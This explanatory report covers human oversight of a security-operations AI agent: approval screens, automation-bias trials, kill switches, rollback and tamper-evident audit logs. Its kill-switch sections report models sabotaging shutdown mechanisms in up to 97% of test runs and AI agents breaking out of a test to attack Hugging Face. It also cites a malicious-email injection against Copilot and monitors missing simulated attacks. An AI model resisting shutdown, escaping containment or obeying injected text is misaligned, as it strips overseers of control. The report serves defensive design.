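Human oversight of an AI's actions takes three forms. Approval means the AI waits to act until a person agrees. Supervision means the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Review means a person examines the action afterwards, perhaps the next morning.

The choice between requiring approval and supervising the agent matters most when nobody is paying attention. If nobody answers a request to isolate the file server, the server stays connected, which is good if the alert was false but bad if an intruder is copying files. A supervised agent isolates the server either way. Review comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but it can keep the agent from repeating it.

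Under a veto window, the agent acts unless someone objects within, say, 15 minutes. This is supervision rather than approval, because no one has to agree before the agent acts. A standard should specify for each action whether it goes ahead when no one responds.

### What a real approval needs

Kang and colleagues argue that a dashboard is not oversight unless a qualified person can understand the proposed action and override it in time. When the agent asks to isolate the file server, a real approval needs:

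- a qualified person, who knows what the server does and who depends on it
- enough time to read the case before deciding
- the evidence itself, such as the sign-in records, as well as the agent's summary
- the consequences, including how many people will lose the server and how to reconnect it
- a practical option to refuse, with something else to try, such as disabling one account

Designers of approval processes can easily neglect refusal. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification, tired analysts will approve. Analysts who expect blame only for the attacks they let through will also approve.

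*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the evidence and the consequences matter when people judge an AI agent's requests. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file it had built from raw invoice data that the user had told it not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

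| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last drop, from 33% to 24%, could be chance, since only 20 people used each screen. The volunteers also were not security analysts judging their own network. Still, even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the bad requests.

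*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command that runs a script without showing what the script does. In 80, users had approved everything in advance to avoid the prompts.

The company's approval screen should therefore show that isolating the file server will cut off 200 people, and link to the records behind the request. The gateway and the logs should supply those facts, rather than the agent. Hossain and colleagues' design likewise does not use the agent's own account of what it did.

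### Intervention probability and the slow tail

SecODD puts a number on "enough time" with its intervention probability, the P in the apportionment formula:

P(s, t) = Pr(qualified override within τ, given s and t)

Here s is the agent's control state, t is the moment and τ is the time limit. The moment matters because a SOC with six analysts at noon may have only one at 3 a.m., who may be asleep. The override delay is the time a person takes to override the agent. In Kang and colleagues' audit, human control passes if the 95th percentile of that delay is within the limit and two people have approved any high-impact action. They describe these thresholds as defaults that an operator can change.

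Suppose the company sets τ at 15 minutes, about half the time an average intruder takes to reach a second machine. In one quarter, its agent sends 200 requests for approval.

| | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Median response | 3 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 95th percentile | 11 minutes | 70 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Answered within 15 minutes | 157 (98%) | 18 (45%) | 175 (88%) |

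The company fails the test because its 95th percentile response time is 48 minutes, although the SOC manager could truthfully report a median of four minutes. More than half of the night requests missed the limit. With a 15-minute veto window, the agent would have carried out 22 of the 40 night requests before anyone responded.

Acknowledgement logs show only how soon somebody responds. An analyst who approved everything within a minute would score perfectly. To learn whether people refuse bad requests, the SOC needs unannounced drills in which the agent asks for something wrong and the gateway discards the order if anyone approves it. If analysts refuse 14 of 20 such requests, or 70%, the company can estimate P as

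day: 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 0.69

night: 0.45 × 0.70 ≈ 0.32

The night estimate assumes that a tired analyst judges as well as a rested one, so some drills should take place at night. The estimate is also imprecise, because 18 answers out of 40 are consistent with a true rate from about 30% to 60%.

### How fast intruders move

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest (2026), another security vendor, found an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of four minutes. It also reports that automation can contain a threat within four minutes, compared with "up to 16 hours" by hand. ReliaQuest sells automation, and its comparison is between a good automated result and a very bad manual one.

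Criminals also hand over access to each other faster. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the report advises SOCs to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

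Attackers' use of AI agents has made breakout time, which measures how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another, less informative. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*, draws on CrowdStrike's account of an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation. The attacker's AI agent switched tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked it, and 17 minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that handles sign-in. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from the measure. Some thieves never need a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

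A person who answers in four minutes can therefore still stop the average intruder, but only an action authorised in advance can stop the fastest ones. Many intrusions are much slower. Mandiant's median dwell time, how long an intruder is present before anyone detects it, rose from 11 days to 14. In those cases the SOC loses far more time to late detection than to approval.

### Whether analysts catch the AI's mistakes

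Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. People may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow its advice when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias with AI tools and says it appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Automation bias may also depend on whether people care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their real work found weak or no evidence of bias. Security analysts might therefore do better than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers.

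The best direct test of human approval is only partly reassuring. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the trial. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group worked without them. Each analyst received 25 emails, and Bono had replaced the agent's correct verdict with a wrong one for two of them.

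| | With the agent's verdict | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless emails correctly cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious emails missed, where the agent had wrongly cleared them | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless emails judged malicious, where the agent had wrongly flagged them | 54% | 48% |

The agent made analysts better at recognising harmless email but much worse at noticing when it had cleared a malicious one. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp its malicious verdicts, because the difference between 54% and 48% is not statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one harmless email that the agent had called malicious, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 15 percentage points. Analysts got about half of these emails wrong with or without the agent. The scoring may have encouraged this, because catching a malicious email earned four points and correctly clearing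 a harmless one earned only one.

Bono concludes from the 46% that if analysts mostly agree when the agent clears an email, their review adds little, and the product might as well close those emails on its own. Analysts who had not seen the agent's verdict missed only 17% of the malicious emails, so the invented company could instead hide the agent's recommendation on a random sample of alerts until an analyst has decided. Hiding it on every alert would give up the gain in the table's first row.

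There is much less evidence from long-term use. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI in network and IT operations, based on a main search completed at the end of May 2026 and updated to 28 August. It found no study mainly about how people work with an AI agent over a long period, and so no measurements of automation bias, review fatigue or loss of skill under sustained use.

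The closest later work, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, September 2026), describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an agent that could read data but change nothing. Six other analysts used the agent on 108 tickets. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. They often overruled it because they knew the network. For example, the agent was unsure about 15 alerts for a tunnelling service that students there commonly run, and analysts closed them as harmless. One analyst asked where a web domain came from and found that the agent had made it up.

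These analysts did not approve everything. But they were experienced volunteers using an unofficial tool at their own risk, and Banstola and colleagues expect that trust could change if management endorsed it. By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Nobody independently checked the tickets, so the study could not measure how many of the agent's errors the analysts missed.

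### How approval becomes routine

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop reading them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust, so it is poor evidence for giving an agent wider authority.

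A more reliable agent can make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects the problem to the "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them practise the underlying work. It is a position paper with no new experiment, but its argument fits SOC work, where an analyst who has approved 300 correct isolations has had little practice at spotting a wrong one.

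Sending people fewer approval requests may not make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about all 18 actions blocked 60% of the seven. When a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, people blocked 54%. However, the session lasted only 11 minutes, which is probably too short to cause much fatigue.

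A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. A company could easily get the same result by writing "requires human approval" beside every action it finds hard to decide about.

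### Is it safer to approve every action?

The case against universal approval is that it delays good actions and stops few bad ones. The company can estimate both effects. Let w be the share of requests that are wrong, d the share of wrong requests that the approver refuses, C the cost of a wrong isolation and D the cost of waiting when the request is right. Approval saves money on average when

w × d × C > (1 − w) × D

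Suppose that half of the agent's requests are wrong and that the approver refuses half of those, roughly as Bono's analysts did. The table uses the earlier estimates of the cost of an hour's delay, on the assumption that this cost builds up evenly.

| | Saved by refusals, per request | Lost by waiting, per request |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation, 4-minute wait | $100 | $667 |
| Payment server by day, 4-minute wait | $37,500 | $3,333 |
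| Payment server at night, 20-minute wait | $7,500 | $45,000 |

Requiring approval for workstations loses money even when analysts respond quickly. For the payment server, approval is well worth it during the day, even though the approver misses half of the mistakes. At night it costs more than it saves, mainly because of the 20-minute wait. Cutting the wait to four minutes would reduce the loss to $9,000, close to the amount saved. These figures exclude good requests that the approver refuses, which would make approval look worse in every row.

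Defenders of approval reply that averages hide rare, large errors, and that without approval nothing would stop them. In a simulation reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an unchecked language model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack. A SOC that judged the model only by the shrinking queue would have considered it a success.

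This reply is persuasive for servers and for closing alerts, but much less so for workstations, where the caps on isolations already limit how large an error can be, even when no one is awake. The company's board has also reserved decisions about payments and sign-in for humans, whatever the average costs. The company should therefore keep human approval and respond to the night figures by paying for faster cover at night.

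### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show the evidence and consequences | Hossain and colleagues: bad approvals fell from 55% to 24% |
| Approve only high-impact actions | Avoids delay, but Yan found no better scrutiny with fewer requests |
| Pre-approve small, reversible actions | Attack speeds and the cost estimates support it; no trial in a SOC |
| Plant test cases | Bono's planted errors exposed a weakness; nobody there tested whether planting keeps people alert |
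| Batch related requests | None of the experiments above tested it |
| Require two approvers | SecODD requires it for some actions, but none of the experiments above tested it |

The company already follows a policy of requiring approval only for high-impact actions and pre-approving small ones, since it lets the agent isolate workstations without approval. It could extend this policy to servers by pre-approving a smaller action than isolation. When the agent suspects the file server, it could block the server's connection to one suspicious address for 15 minutes while an analyst reads the case. An intruder with another way in would get past the block, but a mistaken block would interrupt very little.

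Batching approval requests saves an analyst from reading the same evidence 195 times in an outbreak, but an analyst who approves a batch carelessly could disconnect 195 machines with one click. The company should batch only requests that rest on the same evidence, and let the approver remove individual machines from the list.

Two approvers catch more mistakes if they judge independently. If each refuses half of the bad requests, only a quarter get past both. The second approver should not see the first one's answer, or the two may make the same mistake. The drawback is delay. At night, when each analyst has a 45% chance of answering within 15 minutes, the chance that both do is

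0.45² ≈ 20%

If the company pages two analysts and lets either one decide, the chance of an answer in time is

1 − 0.55² ≈ 70%

Two-person approval therefore suits actions where a mistake would be worse than a long delay, such as isolating every sign-in server at once. For the file server at 3 a.m., the company would do better to have two people on call and require approval from only one of them.

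Planted test cases are worth having for measurement alone. The agent made no mistakes on Bono's original 93 emails, so without the planted ones the trial could not have shown what analysts do when the agent is wrong. Two fake requests a week would give the company about 25 results a quarter, enough to notice if analysts had stopped refusing altogether but too few to detect a small decline in refusals. Analysts should know that the tests exist but not which requests are tests, and managers should use the results to fix the screen and the staffing before they question anyone's diligence.

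## Stopping the AI and undoing its actions

The invented company needs a way to stop its agent and a way to undo what the agent did, because human approval does not cover actions the agent takes alone and cannot catch a bad request once an analyst has approved it. An organisation can have one of these abilities without the other, as two failures of ordinary software showed.

### A runaway trader and a faulty update

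Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, could not stop its trading software in time. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm updated its order-routing program in July 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August that server ran old code that no longer tracked which orders had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

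Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. A monitoring screen showed the growing number of shares but was not connected to anything that could block orders. The firm also had no procedure for halting the router. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then began to run the old code too.

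A US rule already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 explicitly require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, though this does not reverse trades that have already gone through.

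In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its endpoint software on Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could fetch the corrected file, so staff had to delete the faulty one by hand on each machine. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get 99% of its Windows software back online. No AI agent was involved, but Kang and colleagues cite the outage as evidence that security tools can themselves take services down.

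The hypothetical company's agent acts through the same kind of endpoint software. An isolated workstation can still reach the SOC's tools, so staff can reconnect it to the network remotely. If the agent could also shut machines down or change their network settings, a mistake might cut the connection to those tools, and help desk staff would have to visit each affected machine.

### Four kinds of kill switch

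"Kill switch" can refer to several controls of very different breadth.

| Control | What it stops at the invented company | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one class of action | Isolations without approval | Log searches, case notes and requests for approval |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Anything new that the agent does with its account | Other agents, and jobs that a tool has already accepted |
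| Close the tool gateway | Every action by every agent that uses the gateway | The models, which keep producing requests |
| Halt the whole system | The models, the agents and the gateway | Analysts, separate playbooks and the effects of earlier actions |

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe more levels for policymakers, from blocking a single network address to disconnecting a data centre. They recommend finding the least disruptive control that will halt the incident, and knowing in advance who operates it and how to check that it worked. If a detection rule is faulty, the company only needs to pause isolations, since the agent's searches are still useful. If an attacker may be steering the agent, the company should also revoke the agent's credentials, because the searches could leak data.

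Vendors have begun to sell controls for stopping AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that cuts agents off from the resources they need.

### A stop, step by step

Suppose the agent isolates nine workstations in half an hour, treating each as a separate incident. The employees who call the help desk had only opened a new expenses form. An analyst suspects a faulty detection rule and presses stop, which anyone on shift is allowed to do.

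The first step should be to close the gateway to the agent, because this takes effect at once. The agent can keep requesting isolations, but the gateway refuses them. Telling the agent's own software to stop is less reliable. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the controls in six widely used open-source toolkits for building agents. In all six, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the toolkits could pause for human approval, but in each, another action planned for the same step went ahead during the pause.

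Language models triggered that last fault in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks written to make it possible. On more ordinary tasks, they took one action at a time and so did not trigger it. Khan also built a gate outside the toolkits that blocked every violation and added about a millisecond to each action. Like the company's gateway, it works only if every action has to pass through it.

The analyst then deals with orders that have already left the gateway. If a laptop is switched off, the endpoint product may hold the order to isolate it and carry it out when the laptop comes back on, perhaps hours after the stop. Someone has to cancel that order in the endpoint product itself.

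The agent may also have handed work to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that revocation has to reach the credentials of every sub-agent. But if analysts also use the company's search agent, shutting it down would interrupt their work. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose ending only the work that depends on the withdrawn authority and letting the shared agent continue with the rest. To tell which work to end, the gateway needs its record of who started each request.

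The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials. Software usually signs in with a token, a temporary digital pass. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a one-hour token can keep working for up to an hour after someone revokes it. Five-minute tokens shorten that period, but the agent then stops whenever the service that issues them fails. The invented company's agent has a token only for the gateway, which is already closed. Analysts need the gateway's own credential for the isolation tool, so it stays valid unless an attacker may have copied it.

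Finally, the analyst has to confirm the stop. Zhu and Wang list several signs that look like proof and are not:

| What the SOC sees | What could still happen |
|---|---|
| The agent's software acknowledges the cancellation | Work that it has already passed on takes effect |
| The agent's program has ended | A queue, a timer or another agent carries on |
| The issuer has revoked the token | A credential derived from it still works |

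They allow three results: stopped, not stopped and unknown. An unknown result never becomes "stopped" just because time has passed. In their small test suite, cancellation alone did not stop a scheduled action, but blocking it at the tool that would have carried it out did. The company's analyst can compare the gateway's log with the endpoint product's list of isolated and pending machines, then send a harmless request from the agent's account to check that the gateway refuses it. If the endpoint product cannot list pending orders, the result is unknown and somebody has to keep watching.

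### Why the agent must not control its own stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The experiments used artificial dilemmas and models that newer ones have since replaced. In a benchmark of more realistic situations, models resisted in about 16% of cases. Even that rate is too high for a company that relies on the model's consent to shut it down.

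Staff can revoke the agent's access whatever the model writes. For this to work, the agent must have no control over the gateway's rules, its own account or the machines that staff use to stop it. This is one reason the company put its SOC and help-desk workstations off limits to the agent.

An agent can also be too easy to stop. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. A signed-in user should send the stop order to the gateway rather than message the agent.

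SecODD requires at least two independent channels for putting an agent into its halt state. If each channel failed one time in 20 and the failures were unrelated, both would fail at once one time in 400. But if both channels need the company's sign-in servers, neither will work after an analyst mistakenly approves isolating those servers. The company could use the gateway's console as one channel and an emergency account in the endpoint product as the other, provided the account works without the company's sign-in system and from outside its network.

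Stopping the agent must also reduce its authority and open no new route for attackers, so a stop button must not reconnect every isolated machine. In the safe state, the hypothetical company's agent can't isolate any more machines, and those already isolated stay isolated until a person has checked them. With 20 machines to check and a help desk that handles 60 an hour, the checks cost at most $500 in idle time, while leaving one real attack alone for an hour costs $20,000 on average.

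### Undoing an action before the damage spreads

Rollback comes after the agent is stopped. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint and taking a compensating action for each change it has made since. Few systems can do this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory. It found many fewer mechanisms that could reverse effects outside the agent.

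*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for an exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever undoes the action must already have the power to restore that state without another person's help. And outsiders must not have seen the changed state or acted on it.

Restoring even a perfect copy of an earlier state can do harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, the edits disappeared. In a SOC, restoring last night's firewall rules would also remove a block that an analyst added this morning. A safer procedure reverses only the agent's own change and refers any conflict to a person.

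How quickly an action can be undone matters as much as how it is undone. Suppose an analyst wrongly approves isolating the payment server on payday, when the bank accepts wage payments until 16:00. Reconnecting the server after that would be too late to pay wages that day.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:30 | The endpoint product isolates the server |
| 15:38 | The finance department reports that payments have stopped |
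| 15:45 | An analyst connects the report with the isolation |
| 15:50 | The analyst approves the reconnection, and the rollback starts |
| 15:58 | The server passes its checks and sends the wage payments |
| 16:00 | The bank's deadline passes |

The company pays its staff with two minutes to spare, though it has lost about $17,500 of other business. If the finance department had called five minutes later, the same commands would have brought back the server but not the missed payday. The isolation counts as reversible only if

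time to notice + time to decide + time to undo < time until the damage spreads

which here is 8 + 12 + 8 = 28 minutes, against 30. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise recommends judging an undo by its consequences instead of by whether the command ran.

Under SecODD, every reversible action needs a rehearsed rollback with a time limit, and every high-impact action needs a documented fallback. The instructions for each rollback cover the recovery order, the required permissions and how to verify the result. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act until it passes a new test.

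SecODD measures recovery completion time, which runs from the start of the rollback until the system is safe again. In the payday example this is eight minutes, which makes the recovery look faster than it was because it leaves out the 20 minutes before anyone started the rollback. The company should set its rollback limit by taking the time available before the damage is done and subtracting the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. If 30 minutes are available and noticing and deciding take 20, the rollback can take at most ten. If noticing alone takes 30 minutes, no rollback is fast enough, and the action needs stricter approval or a quicker alarm.

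### Working without the agent

A SOC that halts its agent loses part of its defence. Analysts would have about 14 more hours of work each working day, based on the earlier rate of 11 alerts a day and Prophet Security's average of 75 minutes for a thorough investigation. The company therefore needs people it can call in, and a playbook for containing obvious threats in the meantime.

Based on the earlier figures, a crude playbook that isolated a workstation on every alert would do so wrongly about ten times a day.

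| During a halt | Expected cost per working day |
|---|---|
| For comparison, the agent working normally | $1,400 |
| Playbook isolates on every workstation alert | $4,000 |
| Every alert waits for an analyst | $19,800 |

The playbook avoids most of the loss, but ten wrong isolations a day would use up the quarterly limit of 75 in about eight working days. The playbook would also repeat the original mistake if it used the same faulty detection rule, so staff have to remove that rule before switching the playbook on. The caps on isolations should also apply to the playbook.

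Some halts last longer than eight days, and the company using the AI may have no say in them. On 12 June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to the public one returned only on 1 July. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for such shutdowns. A company could test a second model from another developer and keep it ready. Its analysts should also work some shifts without the agent to stay in practice.

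An attacker may try to make the SOC switch the agent off, for example by sending hundreds of harmless files that look like malware, and then attack. The playbook reduces what the attacker gains. Choosing the narrowest stop does too, because an agent that has only lost the ability to isolate machines can still investigate and page someone.

### Automatic triggers and restart conditions

Knight's staff had warnings, but nothing connected those warnings to a stop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should lead to revoking an agent's access, including leaked credentials, abnormal patterns of requests, hidden instructions in its input, and a change of model or prompt. An agent can also make a first mistake worse by trying to fix it, as an engineer warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The invented company could adopt these triggers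 alongside its caps:

| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Three confirmed wrong isolations in a day from one detection rule | Isolations based on that rule need approval |
| The model or its instructions change without notice | Every isolation needs approval |
| The gateway cannot write to its log | Every isolation needs approval |
| The agent tries to isolate a machine that staff have just reconnected | The gateway pauses all isolations |
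| The agent searches for passwords unrelated to its alert | The gateway revokes its credentials and pages the SOC manager |

Simple counts and fixed rules make better triggers than another AI's judgement of whether the agent is misbehaving. Axios reports that Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, describes a test of the company's automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, the monitoring never caught half of them, and it caught only eight every time. Such monitoring is still worth having, but it should not be the only trigger.

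Restarting gets much less attention than stopping. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents on AI and found that none gave a complete account of when a stopped system may resume. At the invented company, the SOC manager or the CISO makes that decision, and the standard could require that:

- someone has found the cause, and the repaired agent handles the alerts from the incident correctly in a test
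- staff have checked every machine that the agent isolated
- the gateway has discarded all requests from before the stop
- the agent has new credentials
- the latest rollback rehearsal met its time limit
- a person approves the first ten isolations, which at about two a day takes a week

Discarding old requests prevents a fault that Khan found in two of the six toolkits, where a run that resumed after a pause repeated actions it had already taken. Without this step, the company's agent might isolate the nine workstations again just after the help desk had reconnected them.

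### Do kill switches contain incidents?

In the November opinion piece *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) claims that kill switches are obsolete but containment is still viable. ABI Research's *License to Kill* makes a similar case from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABI Research argues that revoking access is not enough without containment, and that OpenAI, which had no internal monitoring to detect the attempts, could only react.

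The incident supports part of this argument, because a kill switch doesn't help a company that does not know its own agent is causing the harm. According to Perez, some 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

But OpenAI had also meant to contain those agents, and they got out. Even when containment works, it allows any harm that stays within its limits. The agent in the earlier example wrongly isolates nine workstations an hour, just under the cap. After 24 hours, it will have isolated 216, at a cost of $86,400. Stopping it after two hours would limit the cost to $7,200. Without the cap, those two hours could cost $1.2 million. Calling the kill switch "dead" is an overstatement, because it limits how long the harm lasts, while the cap only limits how fast it grows.

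A more serious objection is that many organisations may not have a working kill switch. In *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), a poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, 56% did not know how long their organisation would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether it had a documented process for doing so. According to an advance release from ISACA (2026), 32% thought their organisation could do it within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA also reports that only 12% had a documented process that they tested regularly.

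Many of those respondents work in audit or privacy and would not operate the switch themselves, so their organisations may have one they don't know about. The poll also asked about AI systems in general, and revoking one agent's access could be quicker than halting a whole system, or slower if nobody knows which credentials the agent holds.

Perez's evidence comes from 1,213 recorded AI incidents that caused actual harm, roughly 80% of which involved no stop at all. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact percentage is uncertain. An organisation can get a better figure for itself by timing an unannounced stop, from the first alarm until somebody confirms that no order is still pending.

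## Audit records

Once the SOC has stopped its agent, working out why nine employees lost their network connections depends on records made before anyone knew there was a problem. Outsiders rarely have enough information to explain an incident. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the public advisories describe what happened but omit the details that would show why the assistant complied. An investigator would need the email, the prompts and outputs at each step, the model's reasoning and the change history of Microsoft's defences.

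### One isolation, field by field

The table gives a sample record for the first of the nine workstations.

| Question | Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | Alert | Number 58113, from detection rule 214, version 9 |
| | Evidence | 18 searches, with a copy of every row they returned |
| | Known gaps | Sign-in logs were six minutes behind |
| What was it permitted to do? | Policy | Action boundary version 12, gateway rules version 31 |
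| | Checks | All five conditions passed, with the value of each |
| What did it do? | Request | Isolate workstation 2207; reported probability 35% |
| | Order sent | The gateway's exact command, at 10:42:07 |
| Which version did it? | Model | The vendor's name for the model and its release date |
| | Instructions | Prompt version 17, isolation playbook version 6 |
| Who approved it? | This isolation | Nobody; the boundary did not require approval |
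| | Standing authority | Granted by the CISO on 2 September |
| What changed? | Immediate effect | The endpoint product confirmed the isolation at 10:42:09 |
| | Later entries | Help desk reconnected the machine at 11:30; the file was a harmless expenses form |

An audit record needs separate fields for the agent's request and the gateway's order. If the agent asked to isolate workstation 2207 and the gateway isolated 2270, comparing the fields shows that the error was in the gateway. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) separates the two in its design for recording agents' actions. Its record also shows whether another agent delegated the work and what text any approver saw.

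The versions matter because any of them could have caused the mistake. The investigator would probably start with version 9 of the detection rule and check whether version 8 also flagged expenses forms. Kang and colleagues propose giving each model, prompt, policy, plugin and playbook its own identifier, and recording actions the agent considered but did not take. The company should also log requests that its gateway refuses, since a run of refusals may be the first sign of a fault.

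Fixed fields also make records easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated log and searched it for the policy check on the harmful action. A plain text search returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search on the right field returned only that one. They wrote both the log and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

### Logging, traceability, explanation and auditability

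Vendors sometimes use these four words interchangeably, but a product can provide the first without the others.

| Term | Meaning | For workstation 2207 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Recording events as they happen | There is an entry for the order at 10:42 |
| Traceability | Linking an action to the inputs, versions and people behind it | The order leads back to rule 214, version 9 |
| Explanation | An account of why the system acted | The agent took the form's script for malware |
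| Auditability | Letting an outsider check the record without having to trust whoever kept it | Internal audit can confirm that nobody has altered the entry |

Even with good traceability, investigators still have some work to do. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a bank whose chatbot gave a customer unsuitable financial advice. An audit trail would show which versions, configurations and approvals were in force. The bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why that customer received that advice.

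### Hash chains

An administrator can edit an ordinary log file. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable but does not prevent them. It uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code. Changing the record changes the code, and nobody has a practical way to find a second record with the same code.

In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash of the previous hash and the new record:

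h(i) = H(h(i − 1), record(i))

A toy function shows how this works. H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new record and keeps the last three digits, starting from h(0) = 0. Suppose an engineer later changes the agent's reported probability from 35% to 85% to make the isolation look better justified.

| Entry | Number recorded | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
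| 1. Agent reports a 35% probability | 35 | 35 | 85 |
| 2. Gateway isolates workstation 2207 | 2207 | 452 | 802 |
| 3. Help desk reconnects it after 48 minutes | 48 | 212 | 662 |

An auditor who recalculates the first hash gets 85, but the log still has 35, so the edit is obvious. If the engineer corrects that hash, the second one no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes are 64 characters long and far harder to forge than three-digit ones.

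### What the chain cannot prove

An engineer who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash. The edited log above, with hashes 85, 802 and 662, is internally consistent. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 212, could tell that the log had been altered.

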